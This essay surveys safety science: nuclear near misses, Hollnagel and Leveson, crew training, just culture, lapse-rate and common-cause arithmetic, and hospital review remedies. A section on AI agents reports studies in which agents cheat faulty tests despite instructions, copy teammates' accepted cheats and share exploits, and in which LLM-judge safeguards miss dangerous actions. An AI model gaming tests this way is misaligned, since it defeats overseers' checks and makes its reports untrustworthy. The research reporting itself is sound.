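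The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned the safety records of high-reliability organisations. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he studied the American nuclear weapons command, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation and looked like an excellent example of such an organisation. He found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving a car towards the runway and flashing its lights.

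Sagan argued that a clean record may be due in large part to luck, and that organisations with reputations to protect learn badly from near misses. He also argued that adding safeguards can add new ways to fail, which should trouble advocates of guardrails too. The sabotage alarm was a guardrail, and it nearly launched nuclear-armed aircraft before somebody improvised a way to stop them.

### People who keep imperfect systems working

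Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, built a general theory around improvisation. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) defines "Safety-I" as trying to make as few things as possible go wrong and "Safety-II" as trying to make as many things as possible go right. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, Safety-I investigators study the one failure, while Hollnagel and his colleagues want to know what people did in the other 9,999 attempts.

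One argument starts from the gap between work as managers imagine it and work as people do it. Procedures are written as if the equipment is there, the colleague is free and the patient has one illness. These assumptions are often false, so staff adjust. Their adjustments nearly always succeed, but occasionally several of them combine badly and someone gets hurt. On this view, the same behaviour produces both the successes and the accidents. Reviewers who look only at an accident may forbid the adjustment that led to it, and staff then lose its benefits in all the cases where it helps.

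Suppose a faulty program is corrupting customers' records at three in the morning. The engineer on call could stop it by deleting one table, but last year's review took away that permission to prevent accidental deletions, so the corruption continues. GitLab's recovery also fits the theory, because its official backups had failed and it restored most of its data from a copy that an engineer had made on their own initiative.

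However, the constraints that Hollnagel and colleagues use as examples are mostly paperwork. An emergency doctor who read and obeyed a fifty-page guideline for every headache would have almost no time to treat anyone, and some public health systems nominally have more than 2,000 policies in force. Advocates of guardrails can agree, since they too consider a new policy a weak remedy. The argument applies to a physical barrier only if the barrier blocks something that staff sometimes need to do. A feeding tube that will not fit an intravenous line takes no useful freedom from nurses, but a block on deleting things in production would sometimes stop engineers from doing necessary work.

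Hollnagel and colleagues want to keep Safety-I. They accept that most adverse events are simple enough for familiar methods, or that people can treat them as simple without serious consequences. They think staff need to adjust less in well-engineered industries such as aviation and manufacturing than in health care. Their case is theoretical and rests on the claim that a growing number of accidents do not fit the older methods, though they give no count of such accidents.

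Leveson rejects the contrast between the two kinds of safety, and argues that engineers have always kept people in systems because people can adapt. Her main reply is that people can adapt only if designers let them. They need a sign that something is wrong, accurate information while there is still time to act, and some means of acting. The operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 were highly trained, but the designers had put electrical equipment in the basement. When the tsunami flooded it, the operators lost both their instruments and the power they needed.

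She also doubts that success teaches much. In one hospital, a nurse had never given a particular medicine before a certain kind of operation, and no patient had suffered. The surgeons then introduced a new operation that required the medicine, and nobody told the nurse. Everyone assumed someone else was giving it, and the electronic record did not specify whose job it was. The hospital had three incidents before investigators worked out the causes. A study of the nurse's earlier successes would have suggested that leaving out the medicine was safe.

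Leveson concedes that constraints can cause harm. Locked cockpit doors keep hijackers out, but in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain and flew the aircraft into a mountain. She still favours the lock because she thinks such cases are much rarer than the attacks it guards against. That judgement depends on how often each occurs, and nobody has those figures for most barriers in hospitals and software companies.

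### Teaching crews to speak up

In December 1978, a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing gear problem, until his aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The other two flight crew members had mentioned the fuel, but they had not made the captain understand how little was left. More flying lessons would not have helped much, because all three men already knew the danger of running out of fuel.

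Crew resource management, which airlines began to adopt in the early 1980s, trains people for this kind of situation. Junior crew members learn to state a concern plainly and to repeat it if the captain does not respond. Captains learn to invite challenges and to divide the work so that someone keeps flying the aircraft while others deal with the fault. Crews rehearse these skills in simulators and discuss how they did. J. Paul Reed, an engineer at Netflix, wrote in ACM Queue in 2019 that the idea came from people who looked for patterns across many accidents, airlines and aircraft, not from the list of fixes after any one accident.

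Evaluators have found behaviour much easier to measure than safety. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of the training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and acted differently afterwards, but the reviewers could not establish whether it made flying safer. Airline crashes were too rare to usefully compare trained and untrained crews. Over the same decades, airlines were installing better equipment, including alarms that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground, so if the accident rate fell, evaluators could not tell which change was responsible.

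Even so, the training exposes a gap in the argument that advice cannot prevent slips. It may do little for the captain who has lost track of the fuel. But the co-pilot who has noticed the gauge has to decide whether to speak, which is a choice rather than a slip, and training can influence it. Advocates of structural remedies could rightly reply that a second crew member is a form of redundancy, but that redundancy helps very little if the second person stays silent.

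### When someone ignores a sound rule

The accountability argument concerns people who know the rule, could easily follow it and don't. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two leading American patient safety specialists, made it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009, with hand washing as their main example. In *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (The Health Care Blog, 2009), Wachter wrote that staff at most hospitals cleaned their hands only 30% to 70% of the times they should. When managers told him they were trying to fix the system, he replied that he could see gel dispensers every two feet. His own hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his discharge notes, but would do nothing if he went five years without washing his hands.

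Wachter believes in the system approach and credits it with much of the progress in patient safety. He and Pronovost think "no blame" suits most errors but not this one. *Medical Error and Individual Accountability* (Neerukonda, 2011) lists their conditions for punishment: the rule must be reasonable, the person must have broken it more than once, and education and counselling must have failed. Doctors, nurses and technicians should then face the same penalties, such as losing the right to practise at the hospital for a week or two. They also warned that if doctors never penalise one another, legislators and regulators will conclude that the profession is protecting its own and impose cruder rules.

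Research on hand washing gives some support to the case for vigilance, training and accountability. *Comparative efficacy of interventions to promote hand hygiene in hospital* (2015) pooled many trials and other studies, and found strong evidence for a World Health Organization programme that combines changes to the system with training, feedback, reminders and a safety-minded climate. Adding goals, rewards and accountability brought further improvement. These results concern how often staff washed their hands. Because the programme mixes exhortation with structural change, its success does not show which part was responsible, but the results still count somewhat against the view that hospitals need only provide better dispensers.

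Wachter's version of the argument has a weakness. He writes that patients die because staff "choose not to (or forget to)" clean their hands. A suspension may change the behaviour of a doctor who chooses not to, but it will do much less for one who forgets, and an observer in the corridor cannot tell the two apart. Wachter also welcomed alarms that sound when someone approaches a patient without using the dispenser, which would work for both kinds of doctor.

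In *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, the American lawyer David Marx (2001) gave managers a way to distinguish between human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations. His later version has three categories. In an interview with PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website, he said that managers control both the system around their employees and the choices that employees make within it. In a just culture, managers respond to the quality of the choice, whether or not anyone came to harm.

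| Conduct | A version with the database | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | The engineer types in the wrong window | Console the engineer and improve the display |
| At-risk behaviour | The engineer skips the check on the database's name, as the whole team does, because it has always been fine | Coach the team and find out why the shortcut is attractive |
| Reckless behaviour | The engineer suspects that the window is connected to production and deletes the data anyway to finish early | Discipline |

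The middle row is the most useful because it covers people who take a risk without seeing it as one. It is also the hardest to apply, because a manager has to work out what the engineer believed at the time, and the risk looks much more obvious after a disaster than it did before. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* reports that healthcare leaders can often recite the definitions correctly while their personnel policies discipline people unjustly and discourage learning.

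Leveson also warns that when some organisations and government agencies rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents, staff hid minor incidents that others could have learned from, and serious accidents increased as a result. Wachter and Pronovost would penalise breaches of a rule instead of accidents, which should reduce the temptation to hide harm, but colleagues would still have a reason not to report each other's breaches.

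### Learning as the main product of a review

Reed has a different complaint, that corrective actions can crowd out everything else in a review. He cites a survey in which 91% of respondents considered recording them the core purpose of a review. In the typical one-hour meeting he describes, people go over what happened until someone notices that ten minutes are left, then write down fixes that will supposedly guarantee the outage never happens again. Some of these fixes are already done, and others are so expensive that nobody would take them seriously in any other meeting.

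Reed spent three months observing twelve engineers to see what else a review might be for. They came from development, operations and security teams at a company with a strong record of running its own software. The engineers used old reviews mainly to correct their understanding of how the system worked. In one case, a security engineer disabled some options in a shared library, and another team's service went down a few days later when that team deployed a new version. The review showed that the security team didn't know which versions of its library the rest of the company was using. In another case, a customer-support team in a different state turned out to be handling many security problems without knowing any security engineers to call.

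Teams at this company usually chose their own fixes before the meeting, and could decide to make none. A team could accept small outages if it judged that it could recover from them quickly and had more important work to do. This is more appealing than a list of promises that nobody keeps, the most common failing Google's engineers had found.

The learning still led to structural changes. The security team began tracking library versions automatically, and the company set up a permanent channel between support and security. Without such changes, knowledge from a review stays with the people who attended, and they eventually change jobs. Reed's study also covers only one company, which he chose because it performed well, and he doesn't report whether its way of reviewing led to fewer or shorter outages. The study shows that reviews can teach engineers things that a list of fixes leaves out,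 but a company with frequent outages would be taking a risk if it did without the list.

### Where the two sides disagree

Hardly anyone on either side wants to punish slips, and both sides value redundancy. They disagree partly over wording, since a listening crew can be called either vigilance or a second line of defence. Apart from that, they disagree on four points.

They disagree about whether attention lasts. The carrier researchers saw people stay alert for months, but in an organisation that trained them continuously and had them work among others who were listening. A one-day course for engineers at a software company is a much weaker intervention, and someone could measure how quickly its effect fades.

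Hollnagel and Leveson disagree about how valuable discretion is. Hollnagel expects surprises and wants people to be free to deal with them, while Leveson wants to remove known hazards first and design for surprises as far as possible. The amount of discretion should vary with the work. Emergency department staff face new combinations of problems every day, whereas very few emergencies require someone to delete an entire customer database at once.

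The two sides disagree more sharply about persistent rule-breaking. Wachter points to staff who won't use gel dispensers even when they are everywhere. A defender of the system approach suspects that if half the staff break a rule, something about the work makes it hard to follow. Both can be right about different people on the same ward. But a hospital cannot suspend half its staff, so penalties can only be practical once other measures have made breaches uncommon.

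Finally, they disagree about what a good safety record proves. The Berkeley group saw years without disaster as a reason to study how people worked. Sagan thought the same years might be luck, and Leveson warns that they make people overconfident. A team that has never deleted the wrong database may be careful, or it may have deleted too few databases for a mistake to be likely.

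## Why a rare lapse becomes likely when a task is repeated

An engineer who types a delete command into the wrong window once in a thousand tries is doing well by most standards. But fifty such engineers, each deleting a test database once a week, will make a thousand tries in about five months. A short formula gives the chance that at least one of those tries goes wrong. It also allows a fair comparison between a reminder and a gate, which is a check that allows or rejects a proposed action before it runs.

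### From one try to a thousand

Let p be the lapse rate, the probability that a person or agent makes a given error on one occasion. The probability of getting through one try safely is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the probability of getting through n of them safely is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one lapse is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

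If the chance of a lapse is p = 0.001 per attempt and the task is repeated n = 1,000 times, the chance of no lapses is about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. The average number of lapses is one, but some runs contain two or three and others contain none.

| Lapse rate | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries | In 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
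| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If someone becomes ten times less likely to slip on each try but does the task ten times as often, the chance of at least one lapse stays almost exactly the same. This matters for agents, which can get through ten thousand tries much sooner than a team of engineers can.

A clean record is weak evidence that future lapses are unlikely. By the same formula, if p were 0.003, a team would have about a 5% chance of making 1,000 deletions without a lapse. A team with that record therefore cannot rule out a rate of 0.003 at the usual 95% confidence level, and at that rate it has about a 95% chance of at least one lapse in its next 1,000 deletions.

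### What a reminder and a gate leave behind

Suppose a review orders a reminder that cuts the engineers' lapse rate tenfold, to 0.0001. The chance of a lapse over 1,000 tries falls from 63% to about 10%, but over 10,000 tries it is back to about 63%.

Suppose the review orders a gate instead. The gate never makes a mistake, but it inspects only 90% of the dangerous actions, because the rest go through an old script that bypasses it. A lapse now does harm only if it occurs in the 10% the gate doesn't inspect, so the rate of harmful lapses is 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001. The residual risk, the risk that remains with the remedy in place, is the same as with the reminder.

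A gate that covers 90% of dangerous actions and stops 90% of those it inspects does worse. It stops 81% of lapses and lets through 19%, which leaves about a 17% chance of harm over 1,000 tries. By this arithmetic, the better remedy is the one that leaves the lower residual risk, whether or not it is a guardrail. The case for guardrails therefore has to rest on their coverage, durability and independence.

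A guardrail can prevent a very high share of lapses when it works by withholding a permission, since a login without permission to delete production data can't delete it through a script either. Few people would expect a reminder to prevent 99.9% of lapses.

Durability matters more the longer the work goes on. If the reminder cuts the lapse rate tenfold for the first 1,000 tries and the engineers then forget it, they will make about nine lapses on average over 10,000 tries. The gate with 90% coverage will let through about one, provided nobody adds another route around it.

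How much the company gains from using both the reminder and the gate depends on whether they work independently. If the reminder prevents the same proportion of lapses whether or not the gate covers them, the combined rate is 0.00001, and the chance of harm over 1,000 tries is about 1%. But if engineers remember to be careful only with the commands that the gate already inspects, the reminder adds almost nothing.

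### How often trained people slip

In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) estimated the probability p of many individual errors for the American nuclear regulator. Their estimates for choosing the wrong control on a panel are the closest to the database example. The last column below applies the repetition formula to these estimates.

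| Panel | Probability per operation (range) | At least one error in 1,000 operations (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical controls, told apart only by labels | 0.003 (0.001 to 0.01) | 95% (63% to over 99.9%) |
| Controls grouped by function | 0.001 (0.0005 to 0.005) | 63% (39% to 99%) |
| Lines on the panel show how the parts connect | 0.0005 (0.0001 to 0.001) | 39% (10% to 63%) |

Design makes an even larger difference to how often people turn a control the wrong way. Swain and Guttmann put the error rate at 0.0005 when the control turns the way people expect. When it strongly violates their expectations, the rate is 0.05, rising to 0.5 under high stress.

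These numbers partly reflect what experts already believed, so they are weaker evidence for redesign than they appear. An earlier data bank suggested 0.002 for identical controls, and Swain and Guttmann raised it to 0.003 to allow for conditions in real plants. They then judged that grouping the controls would cut the rate to a third, and that adding the lines would then halve it. For many other tasks, expert judgment was their only source. The NRC, the American regulator, has since compiled broader data from plant operations, simulators, experiments and other industries.

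The estimates also count errors that people immediately put right. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a driver with a 0.01 chance of trying to insert the car key upside down. A driver who starts the car three times a day will do this about once a month and correct it every time. To estimate harm, an analyst has to multiply the error rate by the chance that nobody catches the error in time.

By one estimate, even well-motivated staff ignore a plant procedure about one time in a hundred, because of tiredness, time pressure or other causes. The same source assumes that workers use checklists properly only half the time, and some reviewers of the draft thought even that too optimistic. It gives no figure for errors of judgment, because there were too few cases.

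### Safeguards that fail together

An organisation that cannot make one safeguard good enough can add a second. If each fails 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. Multiplying like this understates the risk when one cause can defeat several safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Two pressure sensors might share a blocked pipe, or two backups might use the same login. Most of the nuclear risk studies completed by the early 1990s found that such failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992).

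The usual correction is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, define beta as the fraction of a safeguard's failures that come from a common cause. Suppose that beta is 0.1. The 1% failure probability of each safeguard then splits into 0.1% from the shared cause and 0.9% from causes of its own. Both safeguards fail if the shared cause occurs, or if each happens to fail separately:

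0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011, or about 0.11%

This is eleven times the figure for independent safeguards, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness reduces it to 0.10%, whereas halving beta reduces it to about 0.06%. An engineer with two backups behind one login would do better to move one of them to a separate login than to add a third behind the same one.

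Nobody knows beta very precisely. A checklist in an international standard for safety equipment gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors, but Rausand and Lundteigen mention criticism that the checklist's scores seem somewhat arbitrary. The IAEA guide suggests 10% as a presumably cautious value for a first pass.

People who check each other's work are also far from independent. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a checker with a written procedure misses 10% of errors, with a range from 5% to 50%. But they assume high dependence when one person acts while the other reads out the steps and checks. Under their formula, the checker's chance of missing an error that the first person has made is then (1 + 0.10) / 2, or 55%. This check would cut the error rate for the identical controls from 0.003 to about 0.0017, whereas an independent check would cut it to 0.0003. When several people check one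 person's routine work in turn, Swain and Guttmann count no further reduction in errors from anyone after the second checker.

Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the American regulator, apply the same caution to operators' responses once an accident has begun. They advise analysts making a first estimate never to set the joint probability of several human errors in a sequence below 0.05, even if the product of the separate probabilities is much smaller.

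AI checkers show a similar pattern. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. One safeguard was a set of fixed rules that matched patterns in the action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% of the actions if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2%. When one of those judges missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time, which is close to what Swain and Guttmann assume for a two-person team.

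Yang could not establish how much of the overlap came from the judges' similarity and how much from some actions being hard for anyone to recognise. The rules were also less independent on an outside set of cases where every safeguard missed most of the dangerous actions. Nobody in the study adapted their actions to get past the safeguards, as an attacker would.

### Limiting damage when nobody knows the rate

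An engineer rarely knows the lapse rate p for a particular task, and a new agent may have no record from which to estimate it. Limiting how much damage one lapse can do still helps, because the average loss is the number of tries times p times the damage from each lapse. If a company has 1,000 equally valuable customer databases and changes its logins so that each reaches only one of them, the worst single lapse does a thousandth of the damage. That holds whether p is 0.01 or 0.00001, as long as the change does not cause more lapses.

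Reviewers can also check this kind of limit more easily. They can find out what a login can reach by reading its permissions or trying it on a test system, whereas they would need to watch thousands of tries to know whether a reminder has made p low enough.

The limit has to apply to the whole run of errors, though. An agent that has misunderstood its task may delete all 1,000 small databases one by one. A cap on deletions per hour gives someone time to notice. Some harms can't be divided this way, since leaking a single master password may be as bad as leaking a hundred.

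### Whether agents' lapses are independent

Rausand and Lundteigen list features that make several devices vulnerable to the same cause of failure, including shared software, procedures and environment. Copies of an agent may share all three. They run on the same weights, the numbers a model learned in training, and often receive the same system prompt, so one ambiguous sentence can mislead every copy that encounters the same situation. Their lapses will not match perfectly, because their tasks differ and models usually generate text partly at random.

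Shared causes change how lapses are distributed, even if the average stays the same. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI agent each have a 0.1% chance of deleting a different customer's database. If their lapses are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one deletion and less than a 1% chance of more than four. If their lapses are perfectly linked, there is a 99.9% chance that nothing happens and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 databases are deleted. The average is one deletion in both cases, but a company that can easily restore one database may not survive losing 1,000.

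Using different models only partly solves the problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on the same 17. That is about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict, although mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. Both studies measured wrong answers to questions, so they are only indirect evidence of how often agents would take the same dangerous action.

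Agents that read each other's work can also fail in a cascade, with one agent's lapse prompting the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions told them not to bypass tests or write code to fit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

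Vaid ran most of the experiments on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The repetition formula gives a team of 16 such agents working separately about a 69% chance of at least one cheat, but on average only about one of them would cheat. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of earlier submissions, which automatically labeled a program "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

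Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, in which every agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

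The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. The rates come from tasks that could not be completed honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating is closer to a knowing violation than to a slip, so the results don't show that a slip such as typing in the wrong window would spread the same way.

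Something similar has happened outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a system that automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an incident in which agents shared exploits on a message board, but cautions that the agents that found the board may already have been looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

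Exhortation worked surprisingly well in some of Vaid's experiments. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 of 80 after one honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 of 80 after two warnings. But when an automatic check had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The check was meant to be a safeguard, but its acceptance of the cheat undid most of the warning's effect.

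## What reviews recommend and whether stronger remedies prevent more harm

Researchers have rated thousands of hospital corrective actions on the action hierarchy, so they know fairly well what reviews recommend. They know much less about whether actions at the top of the hierarchy prevent more harm than those at the bottom, because few hospitals count recurrences after a review. A finding that 80% of a hospital's remedies are weak by the hierarchy's definition would not show that stronger ones would have made patients safer.

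### What hospitals order after an incident

*Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident Investigations* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) is the widest survey, reviewing eleven earlier studies that together covered 2,818 investigations at 171 hospitals. Lea and colleagues extracted 4,579 recommendations and agreed on a category for each. They classed 6.8% of the 3,262 that fitted the hierarchy as strong. Training accounted for 1,257 recommendations and forcing functions for 16. Another 656 were too vague to classify, including 280 from a single Brazilian hospital that amounted to "provide counseling". That hospital supplied more than a quarter of all the recommendations, so it strongly affects the totals.

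Hong Kong's public hospitals, which are part of the same pool, did worse than average. In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) read all 214 investigations of serious events from a two-year period. Two of the three independently rated every recommendation, with moderate to good agreement, and the third settled disputes. They rated 82% of the recommendations weak, and 61% of all recommendations were for training, education or counselling.

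Australian hospitals looked better in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (2025), for which Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues randomly sampled 300 investigations from 2022 and 2023, all into incidents with the highest level of harm. One researcher rated each report and the team discussed unclear cases every week, but they did not report how often two raters agreed on an action's strength. Almost every report described its investigation as taking a systems approach, yet 32 of the 300 attributed the incident only to the people involved.

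Everyday errors get less attention than serious incidents, so they might lead to even weaker remedies. Valkonen, Haatainen and colleagues (2024), in *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports*, studied 5,463 reports from Kuopio University Hospital in Finland. One researcher coded the strongest action in each report, using a scale the team had built from three published scales. Managers had recorded a forcing function in one report.

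| Study | What the researchers rated | Strong | Intermediate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lea and colleagues | 3,262 recommendations from several countries | 6.8% | 28.2% | 65.0% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 760 recommendations in Hong Kong | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 1,314 ratings of 1,006 recommendations in Australia | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Valkonen and colleagues | Recorded actions in 5,463 Finnish error reports | 1.9% | 9.2% | 47.1% |

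In the remaining 42% of the Finnish reports, managers recorded no action or one too vague to rate.

The share of strong actions is low in every study, and that finding is solid. The split between intermediate and weak actions is much less solid because it depends on some odd rules. In all three studies of formal investigations, revising an existing policy counted as intermediate, while in the pooled review and in Hong Kong, writing a new one counted as weak, though the difference probably matters little to patients. Revised policies and guidelines were the most common recommendation in Australia, which partly explains why the Australian figures look better.

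The results also depend on whether ratings or investigations are counted. Only 6% of the Australian ratings were strong, but 20% of the investigations included at least one strong recommendation. If one good barrier is enough to stop an accident from happening again, the second figure is more relevant, and a review that orders a barrier and four training sessions has not failed. However, 10% of the investigations proposed only weak actions, which would fall short of the Joint Commission's minimum.

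### Why reviewers settle for weak actions

Shortage of time is the simplest explanation. At a group of Toronto hospitals, staff usually analysed an incident and agreed on remedies in a one-hour online meeting. *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* (Lan, Weatherby and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of these meetings left five to ten minutes for the remedies, much like the software meetings that Reed described. Hong Kong's panels have eight weeks to submit a report, which is enough time to propose a talk for the ward staff but hardly enough to work out how to change the prescribing software.

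Many reviewers have also never learned how to design a remedy. When Kwok and colleagues did their study, Hong Kong's hospital authority had last run central training in root cause analysis in 2009. Panels invited senior doctors for their clinical knowledge, most of whom had trained before medical schools there taught anything about safety systems. Hong Kong is not unusual. None of the eleven studies in the pooled review reported a specific method for turning the causes of an incident into recommendations.

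Reviewers without training can mistake one kind of error for another. The most common root cause in the Hong Kong reports, at 152 out of 504, was that staff had not followed a policy. Many panels called this a violation, but the same reports often described someone who had forgotten a checking step, which HSE classes as a lapse, or who had not been aware of the situation. A panel that believes it has found a violation will tend to re-educate the offender. Kwok and colleagues found that panels generally did this or discussed the incident at a department meeting.

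Reviewers may lack the authority to order anything stronger. A ward team can hold a training session, but it cannot redesign an infusion pump or hire more nurses. *Suicide as an incident of severe patient harm*, a study of Swedish investigations after suicides, found that 85% of cases in 2006 and 2007 led to actions no higher than frontline care. The figure was 65% in 2015 and 75% in 2017 to 2019. Across all three periods, only one case led to an action at the national level.

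In the Finnish study, staff who reported medication errors made 253 strong proposals, but managers recorded a strong action in only 25 of those cases. They recorded a weak action in 98, and nothing or something too vague to rate in 95. Managers may have done more than the files show, because the hospital did not require them to record their actions. Staff did not always propose redesign either, and 23% of their reports simply proposed being more careful.

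Reviews recommend weaker remedies partly because of cost. Bowditch and colleagues cite research in which tight budgets made it hard for managers to endorse recommendations, and investigators doubted that anyone would act on them. An investigator who expects a request for new equipment to fail may reasonably ask for something the hospital will do.

A lack of time and training cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017) studied four British hospital teams that had learned formal methods of hazard analysis and had protected time for the work. The teams were looking for dangers in advance instead of reacting to an accident. Of the 42 safety measures they planned, 35 fell into the study's weakest category. The scale was harsher than the action hierarchy, because it put reducing noise on a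 ward in the same category as training, but the result still suggests that hospital staff think first of changing how people work.

Better review procedures do seem to shift recommendations toward stronger remedies. The Toronto group set aside 30 minutes for recommendations, gave reviewers a guide to the hierarchy and asked them to classify each proposal. The share of recommendations aimed at the system rose from 16% to 30%, although reviewers classified their proposals in only 9 of the 24 reviews with survey data. *Implementing Root Cause Analysis and Action* (Wolf, Gorman and colleagues, 2022) describes a seven-hospital system in Virginia that brought specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment and tasks, into its reviews. The proportion of reviews that produced at least one strong action rose from 19 of 44 to 9 of 13, but with so few reviews, a difference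 that large could easily arise by chance.

The Virginia team also could not find a strong action for one case, in which a new employee had failed to notice that a patient's condition was getting worse. The best remedies anyone could devise were a better induction, mentoring and practice in a simulator. Some recommendations may be weak because the problem is difficult.

### How much evidence stands behind the ranking

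Hospitals use these hierarchies with "minimal empirical evidence", according to Lea and colleagues. Most of the rankings came from other industries, and they rest on a plausible theory about human attention and on expert judgement. The Finnish team compared three published scales before building its own and found that they often disagree, whereas they would presumably agree if the experts were drawing on well-established results.

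| Action | Hettinger and colleagues' scale (four levels) | IHI's action hierarchy (three levels) | Institute for Safe Medication Practices (three levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing function | High | Strong | High |
| Automation | High | Medium | High |
| Simplifying a process | Moderate | Strong | Medium |
| Checklist | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Warnings and reminders | Low | Weak | Medium |
| Telling staff to be more careful | Minimal | Weak | Low |

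They agree at the extremes, on forcing functions and on telling people to be careful. Most of the disagreement concerns the actions in between.

Rating an individual action also takes judgement. After one incident, the Virginia hospitals fixed a ventilator permanently to the wall and put magnetic-field alarms on portable equipment. The raters scored both actions as strong, although the action hierarchy normally puts alarms in its weakest tier. They had also considered whether an action would prevent a recurrence, which the official scoring guide does not include. That is sensible when planning a remedy, but a researcher who later found that "strong" actions prevented recurrences would partly be testing how well the raters had guessed.

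Direct evidence on whether incidents recur is scarce. None of the eleven studies in the pooled review reported recurrence fully, and one noted that similar incidents kept happening despite repeated investigations. In a study of intensive care at Veterans Affairs hospitals, local managers judged that 47% of 277 completed actions had made things much better, 37% had made them better and none had made them worse. These ratings are managers' opinions of changes at their own hospitals, and the pooled review doesn't break them down by strength of action.

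The Virginia hospitals saw no repeat of an incident once strong actions were in place, but only 13 events were reviewed in the later period. Even if each had a one-in-five chance of happening again, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no repeats. In Toronto, the overall rate of preventable harm fell, but the hospitals were running several other safety projects at the same time, and Lan and colleagues do not credit the new procedure with the improvement.

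### Potassium, ward fittings and the surgical checklist

Studies of whole reviews provide little evidence about harm, so the better evidence comes from individual remedies. The textbook example of a strong remedy is removing concentrated potassium chloride from hospital wards. Doctors give dilute potassium to patients who lack it, but a quick injection of the concentrate can stop the heart. In 1998 the Joint Commission described ten deaths from potassium errors. Eight involved the concentrate, and in six of those someone had mistaken it for another drug, usually because the packaging looked similar. The commission advised hospitals to take the concentrate off the wards and leave dilution to the pharmacy.

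The case for removing the vials is persuasive mainly because the mechanism is so simple. A nurse cannot pick up a vial that is not there, however tired the nurse is. Patient safety specialists regard the removal as one of the field's clear successes. Its effect is poorly measured, though, because nobody knows how many such deaths went unreported before or after, or how many injections the wards gave. The alert was also a warning, which may have made staff more careful wherever the vials remained.

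Veterans Affairs hospitals have better figures for a different physical change. After reviewing suicides on their mental health wards, they began in 2007 to inspect the wards systematically and remove or replace fittings that patients could use to harm themselves. Bradley Watts and colleagues reported in 2012 that suicides on these wards fell from 2.64 to 0.87 per 100,000 admissions. These figures link a top-tier change to deaths and account for the number of admissions. But the study had no comparison group, and at such low rates the result depends on a small number of deaths.

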